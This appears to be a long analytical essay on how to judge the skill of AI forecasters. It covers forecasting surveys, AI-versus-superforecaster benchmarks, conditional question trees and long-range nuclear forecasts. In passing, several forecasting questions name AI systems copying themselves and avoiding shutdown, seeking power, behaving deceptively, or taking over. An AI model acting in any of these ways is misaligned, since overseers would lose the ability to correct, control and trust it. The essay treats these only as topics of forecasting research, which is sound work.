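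In four more questions, forecasters predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. They thought the ratings for cybersecurity and for models acting on their own would more likely than not rise, and both did. They gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise, and it did too. The fourth question, on persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI removed the category within the year.

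When people answered also affected their ranking. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%. Before the announcement, the median forecast for that benchmark was well below the eventual result, and afterwards it was slightly above. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo ranks 41st of 413 overall but 8th of the 138 people who answered before o3. So 33 of the top 41, or 80%, answered after the announcement, compared with two thirds of all forecasters. Unlike De Groot's chess players, who all saw the same board, these forecasters did not all have the same information.

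The survey also replicates the XPT's null result on a smaller scale. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later scored almost the same on average on the benchmark questions, and chance could easily produce the difference (p = 0.39). The first group forecast faster progress on benchmarks such as FrontierMath, but this had little effect on their overall accuracy. Epoch AI points out that people can also agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. Someone who thinks benchmarks measure little of what matters in real work needn't take a very high score as evidence that transformative AI is any closer.

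Many forecasters also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 87% of the ranges for SWE-Bench Verified contained it, but only 58% of those for revenue did. Neither figure shows that the forecasters were too cautious or too confident in general, because all the ranges for a question are checked against the same outcome. If the three companies had grown half as fast, many of these forecasters would have looked well calibrated.

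AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026 and stopped taking forecasts in late January. The questions are about the state of AI at the end of the year, so there are no final scores yet.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

To find people who consistently forecast better than others, researchers need to question the same forecasters repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this since June 2025 through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it plans to continue until 2028. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) describes a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, who receive new questions every month. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and employees of the leading AI companies.

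In the first three rounds, the experts' professions made little difference to their forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between two kinds of expert on a question, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 5% expected by chance alone. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical of AI than people who work in the industry. Experts disagreed widely within each profession, so anyone who wants to know which panelists to trust will have to score them individually.

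The Institute has begun comparing some of the forecasts with results. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, so one lucky solution would add almost seven percentage points. Still, luck is unlikely to explain why a score forecast for 2030 was reached almost at once. The Institute writes that it looks forward to identifying the most accurate panelists and seeing what they believe about other topics. This would repeat the XPT's test with many more questions on AI.

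One question about mathematics shows how much a single event can affect such a ranking. In 2025, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of the most famous and difficult problems in mathematics) by 2040. Another quarter gave 30% or less. If the question resolves as "yes", the first group will have Brier scores of at most 0.04 and the second at least 0.49. That large gap would come from one outcome. The scores would also give no credit for predicting the timing, so a panelist who was confident of a solution in 2039 would get the same score as one who was just as confident of a solution within two years.

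Some of the most interesting questions have no clear outcome. One LEAP question is whether AI progress by 2030 will look slow, moderate or rapid. The panelists themselves will decide the answer, so forecasters predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario. The Institute first reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress, and corrected this after readers objected. A forecaster could be almost certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

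### Who stays ahead

No group of forecasters has stayed ahead from one study to the next. Superforecasters and experts tied overall in the XPT, where the experts did better on AI and worse on climate technology. In the AI Digest survey, people with short timelines did no better than people with long ones. The errors have been more consistent, with forecasters underestimating AI on MATH in 2022, in the XPT, and on LEAP's programming question. In the AI Digest survey, however, the median forecaster was about right on several benchmarks and overestimated progress on SWE-Bench Verified.

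Individuals are harder to follow because few are named in more than one study. Epoch AI mentions that Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting contests, came 14th of 421 in the 2025 survey. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra came 3rd, a result made more impressive because she registered her forecasts a week before the o3 announcement. She writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Her forecasts for 2026 have started less well. In *Hurtling through 2026*, on the same blog, she writes that her January prediction of how long a software task AI could complete already seemed clearly too conservative by early March. She could still rank high at the end of the year, since other people may have been further off.

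Three members of the AI Futures Project who signed their 2025 forecasts came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. The chance that three randomly chosen participants would all finish in the top 41 is about one in a thousand. However, the three are colleagues with similar views, so their results are far from independent. The survey's topics also follow their picture of how AI will develop, and another colleague, Eli Lifland, chose the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved, so he kept his own forecasts anonymous. The three did best on cybersecurity, where they expected faster progress than most, and on public concern, where they expected a smaller rise. This combination is harder to explain by general bullishness about AI. If the same people finish near the top again for 2026, it will be the first real sign of reproducible superior performance on AI questions, though two surveys of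 about a dozen questions would still be a short test.

Forecasters who predict benchmarks well might not do as well on other questions about AI. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that the best-known AI forecasters earned their reputations by taking trends in capabilities seriously, and that politics, economics and culture will increasingly decide how AI turns out. None of these has a trend line that answers questions such as whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI. The large error on revenue in the AI Digest survey fits this argument. An easy further check would be to rank forecasters separately on technical and social questions and see whether the same people rank highest on both.

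### When AI systems forecast as well as people

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark of general questions. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, differed from the superforecasters by an amount that two equally accurate forecasters would often show by chance (p = 0.41). Systems had already matched superforecasters in May on questions generated from regularly published data. By July, Cassi's system also ranked above them on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which more often concern one-off events.

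Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, had raised several objections to ForecastBench earlier in the year in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many of the questions reward quick access to data. New AI systems enter every two weeks, so one of them will eventually beat the human score by luck. The benchmark also leaves out teamwork, revising forecasts as news comes in, and deciding what to ask.

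Most of these objections still apply, and the Institute warns that the comparison becomes less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's other argument, that superforecasters were far ahead on market questions, no longer holds. The comparison puts the AI systems at a disadvantage in one respect, as a reader of *How well can large language models predict the future* noted, because the human score is the median of a crowd. In the XPT, taking the median improved scores by a standard deviation. Cassi's system also combines several models, though.

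High scores on the market questions may not require much judgment, because forecasters see the current market price when they answer. *The copier line* calculates that copying this price every time would have outperformed 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench (84%), and that no forecaster demonstrably beat it. The no-change rule similarly outperformed forecasters in the XPT.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a fairer contest, FutureEval, where people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to rule out luck (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio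 of the probabilities the two teams gave the actual outcome. A 20-point lead therefore means giving that outcome about 1.22 times the other team's probability, and a 0.26-point lead means about 1.003 times. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, so the best people may retain a small edge.

Forecasting can still be a useful test of people. Computers have beaten chess grandmasters for decades, and the Elo rating still measures how well humans play. But chess players compete under supervision and without a computer, whereas forecasters work at home for weeks. An unsupervised tournament may now measure who has the best AI system, or who knows not to change its answer. Organisers could use short supervised tests, though people can't do much research in an hour. They could also give everyone the same AI forecast and score how much each person improves on it. That would be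 closer to what decision-makers need, since they can get the AI forecast cheaply and should pay a human judge only for what the human adds.

The AI systems also provide some evidence on whether general forecasting skill carries over to AI. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, even though the same methods work well elsewhere. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. Some of the experts Alexander spoke to doubt that anything is wrong, and a few surprises with a common cause are compatible with good judgment. But a plausible reason for the pattern is that forecasters give the status quo too much weight on AI questions. Metaculus tells its own bots, in their standard instructions, that good forecasters put extra weight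 on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is sound advice for most questions, but the same habit hurt superforecasters badly on AI questions in the XPT.

Researchers could test this more thoroughly with AI systems than with people, because a system can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. They could give many systems of varying ability both general questions and new questions about AI progress, then measure how closely the two sets of scores correlate. A weak correlation would be a reason for caution about choosing judges of AI futures by their general record. The result might not apply to people, since AI systems learn from similar text and may share weaknesses that people don't have.

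People may also keep an advantage for longer on questions about what would change an outcome. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a given party's election win would change the probability of a stock market crash. The experts Alexander consulted thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions. The Institute is now studying such forecasts with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure the decision's effect directly. They can't do this with a law on AI, but if a judge can't predict the effect of a decision even in a game, there is little reason to trust that judge's predictions about the law.

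## Choosing near-term questions that bear on long-run risk

A forecaster can do well in a tournament on benchmarks and energy prices without answering any question that bears on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Karger and colleagues call this a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that resolve soon and clearly are rigorous, but people can dispute whether they matter. Questions that obviously matter, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, may take decades to resolve. Even for the XPT, which included both kinds, nobody measured which near-term questions were most informative about the distant ones.

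One remedy is to use a cluster of early indicators, which are near-term questions that each have their own link to the same distant outcome. In 2015, for example, experts nominated three early signs of a future in which AI disrupts white-collar work by about 2040. Good indicators correlate strongly with the distant outcome but weakly with each other, since questions that share a cause add little to one another. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock's proposal to combine such clusters with scenario planning. Planners imagine several futures and use the questions to look for early signs of which one is emerging.

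Karger and colleagues admit that their clusters are based on informed observers' hunches and that they have no objective way to check whether those observers choose well. With their second remedy, the conditional tree, people at least state their hunches as numbers.

### The Evidence Ratio

A conditional tree is a chain of questions leading from the next few years to a distant outcome. Each question is there because its answer would change the probability of what follows. To compare candidate questions, Karger and colleagues ask a panel for two probabilities of the distant outcome X, one assuming that an earlier event A happens and one assuming that it doesn't. The Evidence Ratio is

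|mean P(X if A) − mean P(X if not A)| / (ε + average of the two standard deviations).

The standard deviations measure how much the forecasters differ under each answer, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose three forecasters put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, 12% and 14% if A happens, and at 2%, 3% and 4% if it doesn't. The means are 12% and 3%, and the standard deviations are 2 and 1 points, so the ratio of the difference in means to the average standard deviation is 9/1.5 = 6. A second panel gives 1%, 5% and 30% if A happens, and 0.5%, 1.5% and 7% if it doesn't. The means are the same, but the standard deviations are 15.7 and 3.5 points, so the ratio falls to 0.9.

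Everyone on the second panel thinks A at least doubles the risk, but the ratio is low because they disagree so much about how large the risk is to begin with, as people usually do about AI. Questions put to like-minded panels therefore tend to get higher ratios, so it is safer to compare ratios only within one panel.

The ratio also leaves out how likely A is, which Karger and colleagues deal with separately. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would make extinction seem far more likely, but the attack is so improbable that a question about it will almost certainly be uninformative. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are much more likely but would be weak evidence about extinction. Useful questions are about events between these two in both likelihood and relevance to extinction.

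### A tree worked through

Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tree that starts from APPS, a benchmark of programming problems. The first question, with a probability of 50%, is whether AI will score above 70% on APPS by 2030. The next is whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% a year by 2045, and the last is whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

| AI passes the coding benchmark | Chance of growth above 15% | Catastrophe with that growth | Catastrophe without it |
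|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 45% | 20% | 8% |
| No | 10% | 5% | 1% |

Weighting each risk of catastrophe by the chance of reaching it gives:

AI passes: 0.45 × 20% + 0.55 × 8% = 13.4%.
AI does not pass: 0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 1% = 1.4%.

Before anyone knows the answer, the risk is 7.4%, halfway between the two. For contrast, Karger and colleagues show a useless tree that begins with whether the Red Sox will win the World Series. Its later probabilities are the same whether or not they win, so the risk stays at about 9%.

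The coding question was an illustration, so no tournament has had to resolve it, but the answer is effectively yes already. By the end of 2025 the best score on SWE-Bench Verified, another programming benchmark, was 80.9%, and researchers now use AI agents to write and run whole experiments. Someone who accepted every number in the tree should therefore have raised their forecast from 7.4% to 13.4%.

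People can reasonably disagree with some of these numbers. Someone who accepted the rest of the tree but was already 95% sure that AI would pass would have started at 12.8% and should have moved by only 0.6 points. Someone who thinks that coding ability has little to do with catastrophe shouldn't have moved at all. The benchmark result can show who was right about coding ability but not about its link to catastrophe.

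### Seventy-five questions from 24 interviews

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute later built trees from hour-long interviews with 21 specialists in AI and related risks and three superforecasters. Interviewees gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that they thought were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that probability. Most interviews followed one path of growing danger through about 2030, 2050 and 2070. Anyone who supplied one of the best questions would earn $1,000. A separate team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

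Eight superforecasters gave each question about a minute. They then spent about 20 minutes on each of a shortlist, and 11 experts who were worried about AI answered parts of the same list. The researchers scored a question by the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that its answer would be expected to remove. With uncertainty measured as

H(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*),

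the score is

1 − (average H after the answer) / (H now).

A score of 100% would mean that the answer settled whether AI will cause extinction, and 0% that it was irrelevant. Unlike the Evidence Ratio, this score accounts for how likely the event is. It is also calculated separately for each person, so disagreement about the size of the risk does not lower it.

| Question and deadline | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
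|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response is ineffective (2050) | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of bank accounts, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs (2030) | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers have to shut down an expensive AI system that seeks power (2050) | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens are feasible and cheap to make (2030) | 1.37% | 0.18% |
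| Spending on AI is high, but safety is hard and gets little political attention (2070) | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned, meaning that it has the goals its makers intend (2070) | 0.37% | 14.71% |

By the same measure, the coding question in Karger and colleagues' tree would score about 11%, which is three times the superforecasters' best score for a question due by 2030 and almost nine times the experts' best. The invented example made near-term questions look far more informative than either group judged the real ones to be.

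The interviews still seem to have produced better questions than forecasting sites. When the superforecasters rated popular AI questions from two such sites, those due by 2030 scored on average about a ninth as much as the interview questions (p = 0.025). The gap was similar for later deadlines but could have been due to chance (p = 0.10). This isn't a very demanding comparison, because people on forecasting sites mostly choose questions that interest them, such as whether an AI will make a film, rather than questions that could give clues about extinction.

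### How far to trust the ratings

The superforecasters' best question for 2030, about AI shutting people out of ordinary life, ranked first because of one person's answer. That superforecaster gave the event only a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, so this event accounted for half of their total risk (0.005 × 10% = 0.05%). That person's score for the question was 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. Without that answer, the interview questions would still have outscored the popular ones, but by a factor of about six. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two questions on the shortlist.

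The ratings were also unstable. For the questions due by 2030, the correlation between the superforecasters' one-minute ratings and the twenty-minute ratings they gave two months later was 0.03. Everyone gave a question about revenue from deep learning zero in the first round, but it ranked second in the next. One person's rating of the top question rose from 1.8% to 25%. More time to think should improve the ratings, and the researchers had rewritten some questions in between, so the two rounds need not have matched closely. But if people's views on what is relevant change this much, a set of questions chosen from them may depend heavily on when the researchers asked.

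Some answers were incoherent at first. If an event has a 50% chance and would bring a 5% risk of extinction, the total risk must be at least 2.5%, so an estimate of 1% would be inconsistent. In the survey, McCaslin and colleagues flagged such answers and asked people to revise them. This makes the numbers consistent, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows whether people's conditional forecasts over decades are accurate.

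### Two camps look for a question

In April and May 2023 the Institute also tried to find questions that would bring people who disagreed about AI risk closer together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the study, which had 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about the risk. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

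The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Half of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI risk had received since the release of GPT-4, so the sceptics' arguments explain only part of the drop. Both groups could summarise the other side's case well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

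The best question for narrowing the gap by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to reduce the gap for the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

It is hard to find a near-term question whose answer would greatly reduce disagreement about long-run risk. Suppose two people agree that an event has a 50% chance. One puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% if the event happens and 10% if it doesn't, which makes 20% overall. The other says 1% and 0.2%, which makes 0.6%. They will be 29 points apart if the event happens and 9.8 if it doesn't, which averages 19.4, the same as their gap now. Two people can expect to move closer only if they disagree about how likely the event is. But Rosenberg and colleagues note that in the XPT,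 experts and superforecasters often expected similar things of AI in the short term and still disagreed about extinction. Near-term questions can do little to settle disagreements of that kind.

Much of this dispute is about what happens later. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. However, the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30%, to a broader set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years. A sceptic can therefore be right about every question that resolves in 2030 and still learn little about whether the danger comes this century or several centuries from now.

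The participants also thought that near-term economic effects and many advances in AI capabilities were weak cruxes. Karger and colleagues had built their sample tree from such questions, about a coding benchmark and economic growth. One of the strongest cruxes for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a change of mind among people they trust would be a sign of surprising new information. This crux is of little use as a test, though, because it doesn't specify what the peers should look at.

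### What 2030 can settle

Most of the questions the two camps discussed are due in 2030, and nearly all of the 75 from the interviews are due then or later, so neither set can provide a track record yet. One of the 75 is due in 2026. It concerns AI systems helping to develop AI and resolves "yes" if at least two of three things happen: AI alone writes three published academic reviews, AI alone writes three commercial apps, or most leading authors in mechanical engineering say in a survey that they couldn't do their current research without AI. The third can happen only if someone runs the survey, and none of the three is about AI research itself. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened the question about extinction and four of the best indicators to the public, but the series runs until 2100.

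Some of the 2030 questions may be easy to score but still be poor measures. One is whether an AI system from a leading company will behave deceptively, and a company can settle it by publicly reporting that its own system did. An open company might therefore cause the question to be answered yes when a secretive one with a worse system would not.

Once the questions resolve, researchers can score who gave the better probabilities for the indicators and check whether people changed their minds about extinction as they had said they would. There is already some reason to doubt that stated updates capture what moves people. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, two of seven superforecasters raised their estimates of extinction risk, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, although none of the shortlisted questions had come due. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events in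 the meantime or the exercise of thinking through scenarios may explain the increases.

Neither score would test the link between the indicators and extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute asks, but does not answer, how far people should trust one side's estimate for 2100 if that side turns out to be mostly right about AI in 2030.

### Who decides what is relevant

The people who judge whether a question is relevant are the people whose judgment researchers want to test. Someone who says that a coding benchmark matters for catastrophe must already have a view of how AI could cause one. If only one side chooses the questions, its view is built into the test, and the other side may score badly on questions it never thought important.

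Worried experts found the question on aligned AI the most informative of all, and on average a "yes" would have made them more afraid. Superforecasters found it almost uninformative, and on average a "yes" would have made them slightly less afraid. The wording allows for both reactions, because capable, aligned AI would be absent both if AI became capable and dangerous and if it never became that capable. Experts seem to have pictured the first case and superforecasters the second.

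The interviewees were more worried about extinction than the experts in the XPT. Thirteen of the 21 put the risk above 10% and only one put it below 1%, whereas the median XPT expert had said 3%. In most interviews, they also described a path to disaster. This is a limited problem because people who would be alarmed by an event should be reassured if it doesn't happen. But the questions still describe paths that worried people find plausible, and a sceptic might have picked different events.

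Researchers can't easily guess which questions the other side would choose. To shorten the list, McCaslin et al. asked five colleagues who knew the worried experts well to predict which questions those experts would value. For 2030, the colleagues' ranking correlated negatively with the experts' own. The experts' second-ranked question had been picked at random from the bottom half of the colleagues' ranking.

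The choice of the distant outcome is open to the same objection. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years as an existential catastrophe. A commenter on the Institute's summary replied that this definition covers perhaps a quarter of the existential catastrophes they expect from an AI takeover, because AI could seize control and still keep many humans alive. The Institute had also asked for the probability that more than 60% of humanity would die within five years. The median concerned participant gave 32% and the median sceptic 1%. Limited further data suggested that using this outcome instead would have produced much the same ranking of cruxes.

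Karger and colleagues address one-sided questions with adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered the method. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* lists its steps as finding the exact points of disagreement, agreeing on what evidence would settle them, gathering it jointly and publishing whatever it shows. Opponents can agree on questions about AI, since three of the 13 shortlisted questions were in the top half for both superforecasters and worried experts. These included the ones about people losing access to ordinary life and about AI seeking power. Opponents can also swap trees, as *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests, by filling in their own probabilities on each other's breakdown of a problem. This would show whether they disagree about the events or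 about what follows from them.

If both sides agree in advance which results matter, neither can later dismiss an unfavorable one as irrelevant. This is fair to both sides, but they may share a mistaken idea of what matters, and people outside the two camps have had no say. Opponents also don't always change their minds when the evidence arrives. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scientists who had tried adversarial collaboration changed their beliefs, 24% did not, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scientists could run experiments on the point in dispute, which is impossible when the dispute is about extinction.

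Skill at choosing questions may need its own test. Karger and colleagues suspect that specialists build better conditional trees than superforecasters, though they expect superforecasters to forecast more accurately. If so, researchers should look for the two skills separately. In Battleship, a computer can work out which square is most worth asking about, so researchers can score people's choices. The Institute has also tried conditional trees on baseball games, where results arrive quickly and in large numbers, so researchers can check whether the questions people rate as most informative predict who wins.

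## Long-range forecasts that have come due

Most of the questions chosen for their bearing on AI risk won't resolve before 2030. On other subjects, people made forecasts decades ago that can now be scored. These forecasts make it possible to compare people's accuracy at short and long range, which is one of the indirect checks on a stand-in task.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Experts have published long-range forecasts since at least the 1960s, but few are useful for this purpose. In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser looked for usable ones for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know how much to rely on forecasts of ten years or more. His review, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concludes that it is difficult to learn much from such forecasts.

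Many long-range forecasts are too vague to check. In 1964, forecasters predicted that a "central data storage facility with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. What became the internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Other forecasts are precise, but the data to check them are missing. In 1967, forecasters expected about 232 million Americans aged 14 and over by 2000. Graders found two sources for the true number, but they disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

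Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so readers usually can't tell whether someone who was right half the time was appropriately 50% confident or overconfident at 90%. The forecasts are usually not compared with those of a simple rule or an untrained group, so nobody can tell skilled forecasters from people who picked easy questions.

A forecast's score also depends on the grading rule. A study commissioned by Open Philanthropy treated every forecast as a claim about timing. In 1978, forecasters expected 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 to be employed in 1990, and the actual figure was 58.5%. The study marked this forecast wrong because employment had already reached 55% in 1985.

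The most promising forecasts Muehlhauser found were those Philip Tetlock collected for a large project on political experts. Most of the project's 25-year forecasts were due to resolve by 2022.

### Bombs and borders

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. In both years, forecasters judged the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a verifiable test within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The team wanted to give forecasters a fair chance, so it chose topics where change was uncommon but not so rare that there would be nothing to predict.

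Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the 1988 participants counted as nuclear specialists because they said they had spent a good part of their careers on nuclear weapons or their spread. In 1997, eleven people counted as nuclear specialists and nine as border specialists because they rated their own expertise highly and had written articles or other analyses on the topic. The others were highly educated generalists. Participants spent about a minute on each country and answered in steps of 10%, with instructions to round very small chances down to zero. About 65% of answers were zero.

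India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Nine of the 40 questions about borders ended in a change. The table gives the Brier scores, along with those of a rule that assigns every candidate the rate at which change actually occurred. The rule is hard to beat because it uses rates that nobody could have known in advance.

| Topic and horizon | Rate of change | Base-rate rule | Generalists | Specialists |
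|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Looking 25 years ahead, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that did not. The generalists gave 52% and 13%, so the specialists were not just more alarmed but better at telling the two groups apart. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. North Korea tested its first bomb nine years later.

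The specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes at any horizon. They assigned a probability of 37% to the changes that happened within 25 years, slightly less than the generalists' 41%.

The nuclear result is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the test treats 126 combinations of candidate, year and horizon as independent observations when they contain only three events. Pakistan's tests count five times, once for each horizon they fell within in the two surveys. The only event more than ten years after a forecast was North Korea's test, which thirteen people, four of them specialists, had judged in 1988. The specialists' advantage at 25 years therefore rests largely on events within the first ten years and on countries they correctly ruled out.

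The nuclear specialists may also have reasoned more coherently. A constant risk of 10% every five years amounts to 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% over 25 years. Most forecasters who saw a risk at five years raised their later forecasts by less than this formula implies, and the nuclear specialists came closest to it. However, Tetlock and colleagues found no statistically significant link between expertise and how well forecasts fitted the formula overall.

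### How quickly accuracy fell

The most useful finding for judging AI futures is that accuracy fell faster on borders, where specialists had no advantage even at five years, than on nuclear weapons. The average Brier score rose by 0.005 a year on borders and 0.002 a year on nuclear weapons.

Some of this difference is a matter of scale. Between 5 and 25 years, the nuclear specialists' error grew from 0.02 to 0.05 and the error on borders from 0.06 to 0.15, so both became 2.5 times as large. The base-rate rule also does worse over longer periods, because more happens. A better measure is therefore how much of the rule's error the forecasters removed:

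skill = 1 − (forecasters' Brier score) / (rule's Brier score).

Between 10 and 25 years, the nuclear specialists' skill fell from 67% to 50% and the generalists' from 33% to 20%. On borders, both groups fell from 36% to 12%. Accuracy still declined faster on borders by this measure, with only a third of the skill remaining, compared with three quarters for the nuclear specialists. (The five-year results are no help here, because only one country went nuclear within five years of a forecast.)

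These figures can be put into the formula that Karger and colleagues proposed for the decline of accuracy, in which *d* is a number they had to assume. Going from 10 to 25 years multiplies accuracy by

*d*^(√25 − √10) = *d*^1.84.

Solving for *d* gives about 0.85 for the nuclear specialists and 0.55 for borders. Karger and colleagues had tried 0.9 and 0.75. The scores suggest that no single value of *d* works for every topic, but they are rounded to two decimals, which alone could shift either result by 0.1 or more.

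It is much less certain that an early advantage for specialists signals a slower decline. The study covers only two topics, so even if early advantage and rate of decline were unrelated, there would be an even chance that the topic with the advantage also had the slower decline. The horizons also overlap. Anyone who in 1997 gave Pakistan a high chance of testing within five years also had to give it a high chance within 25, so early success automatically carried over to the longer horizon.

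### What would carry over to AI

If the pattern held for AI, researchers could run short tournaments on many AI topics, see where specialists beat generalists, and put more trust in specialists' long-range forecasts on those topics, without waiting decades for results. In the XPT, specialists were ahead on AI benchmarks, which would be a reason to trust their long-range forecasts about AI's capabilities more than those about, say, the politics of AI, unless they proved to have an advantage there too. The pattern would not identify the best specialists, because Tetlock and colleagues compared groups and did not check whether the individuals who did best at five years also did best at 25.

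AI may be a poor match for these topics, though. Predicting in 1988 and 1997 that none of the candidates would go nuclear was right 88% of the time after 25 years, whereas scores on AI benchmarks can rise from nearly zero to nearly perfect in two or three years. Nuclear specialists could also draw on a well-understood technology and four decades of governments building bombs or giving them up. They judged some twenty candidates facing much the same decision, while transformative AI will arrive at most once.

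Tetlock and colleagues attribute the long-range success they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". They expect accuracy to fall faster when the rate of change itself changes, as it would if AI began to speed up AI research. Long-range success is more likely on slow-moving AI topics, such as which countries can make the most advanced chips.

The same forecasters also forecast nuclear war, an event much more like an AI catastrophe. In 1997, the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years and 11% within 25 years. The generalists said 13% and 18%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 to the generalists' 0.73. The two groups gave almost the same chance of nuclear war within a century, 40% and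 42%, so even if the specialists' record justifies trusting them more, doing so barely changes the estimate for 2097. The XPT similarly found no clear link between near-term accuracy and beliefs about AI catastrophe.

### A scenario from 2021

Few long-range forecasts about AI have come due, and those that have are a biased sample. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares this estimate with AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Before 2054, such an estimate can be proved too late but not too early. A list of forecasts resolved before their predicted dates will therefore contain only forecasts that were too slow.

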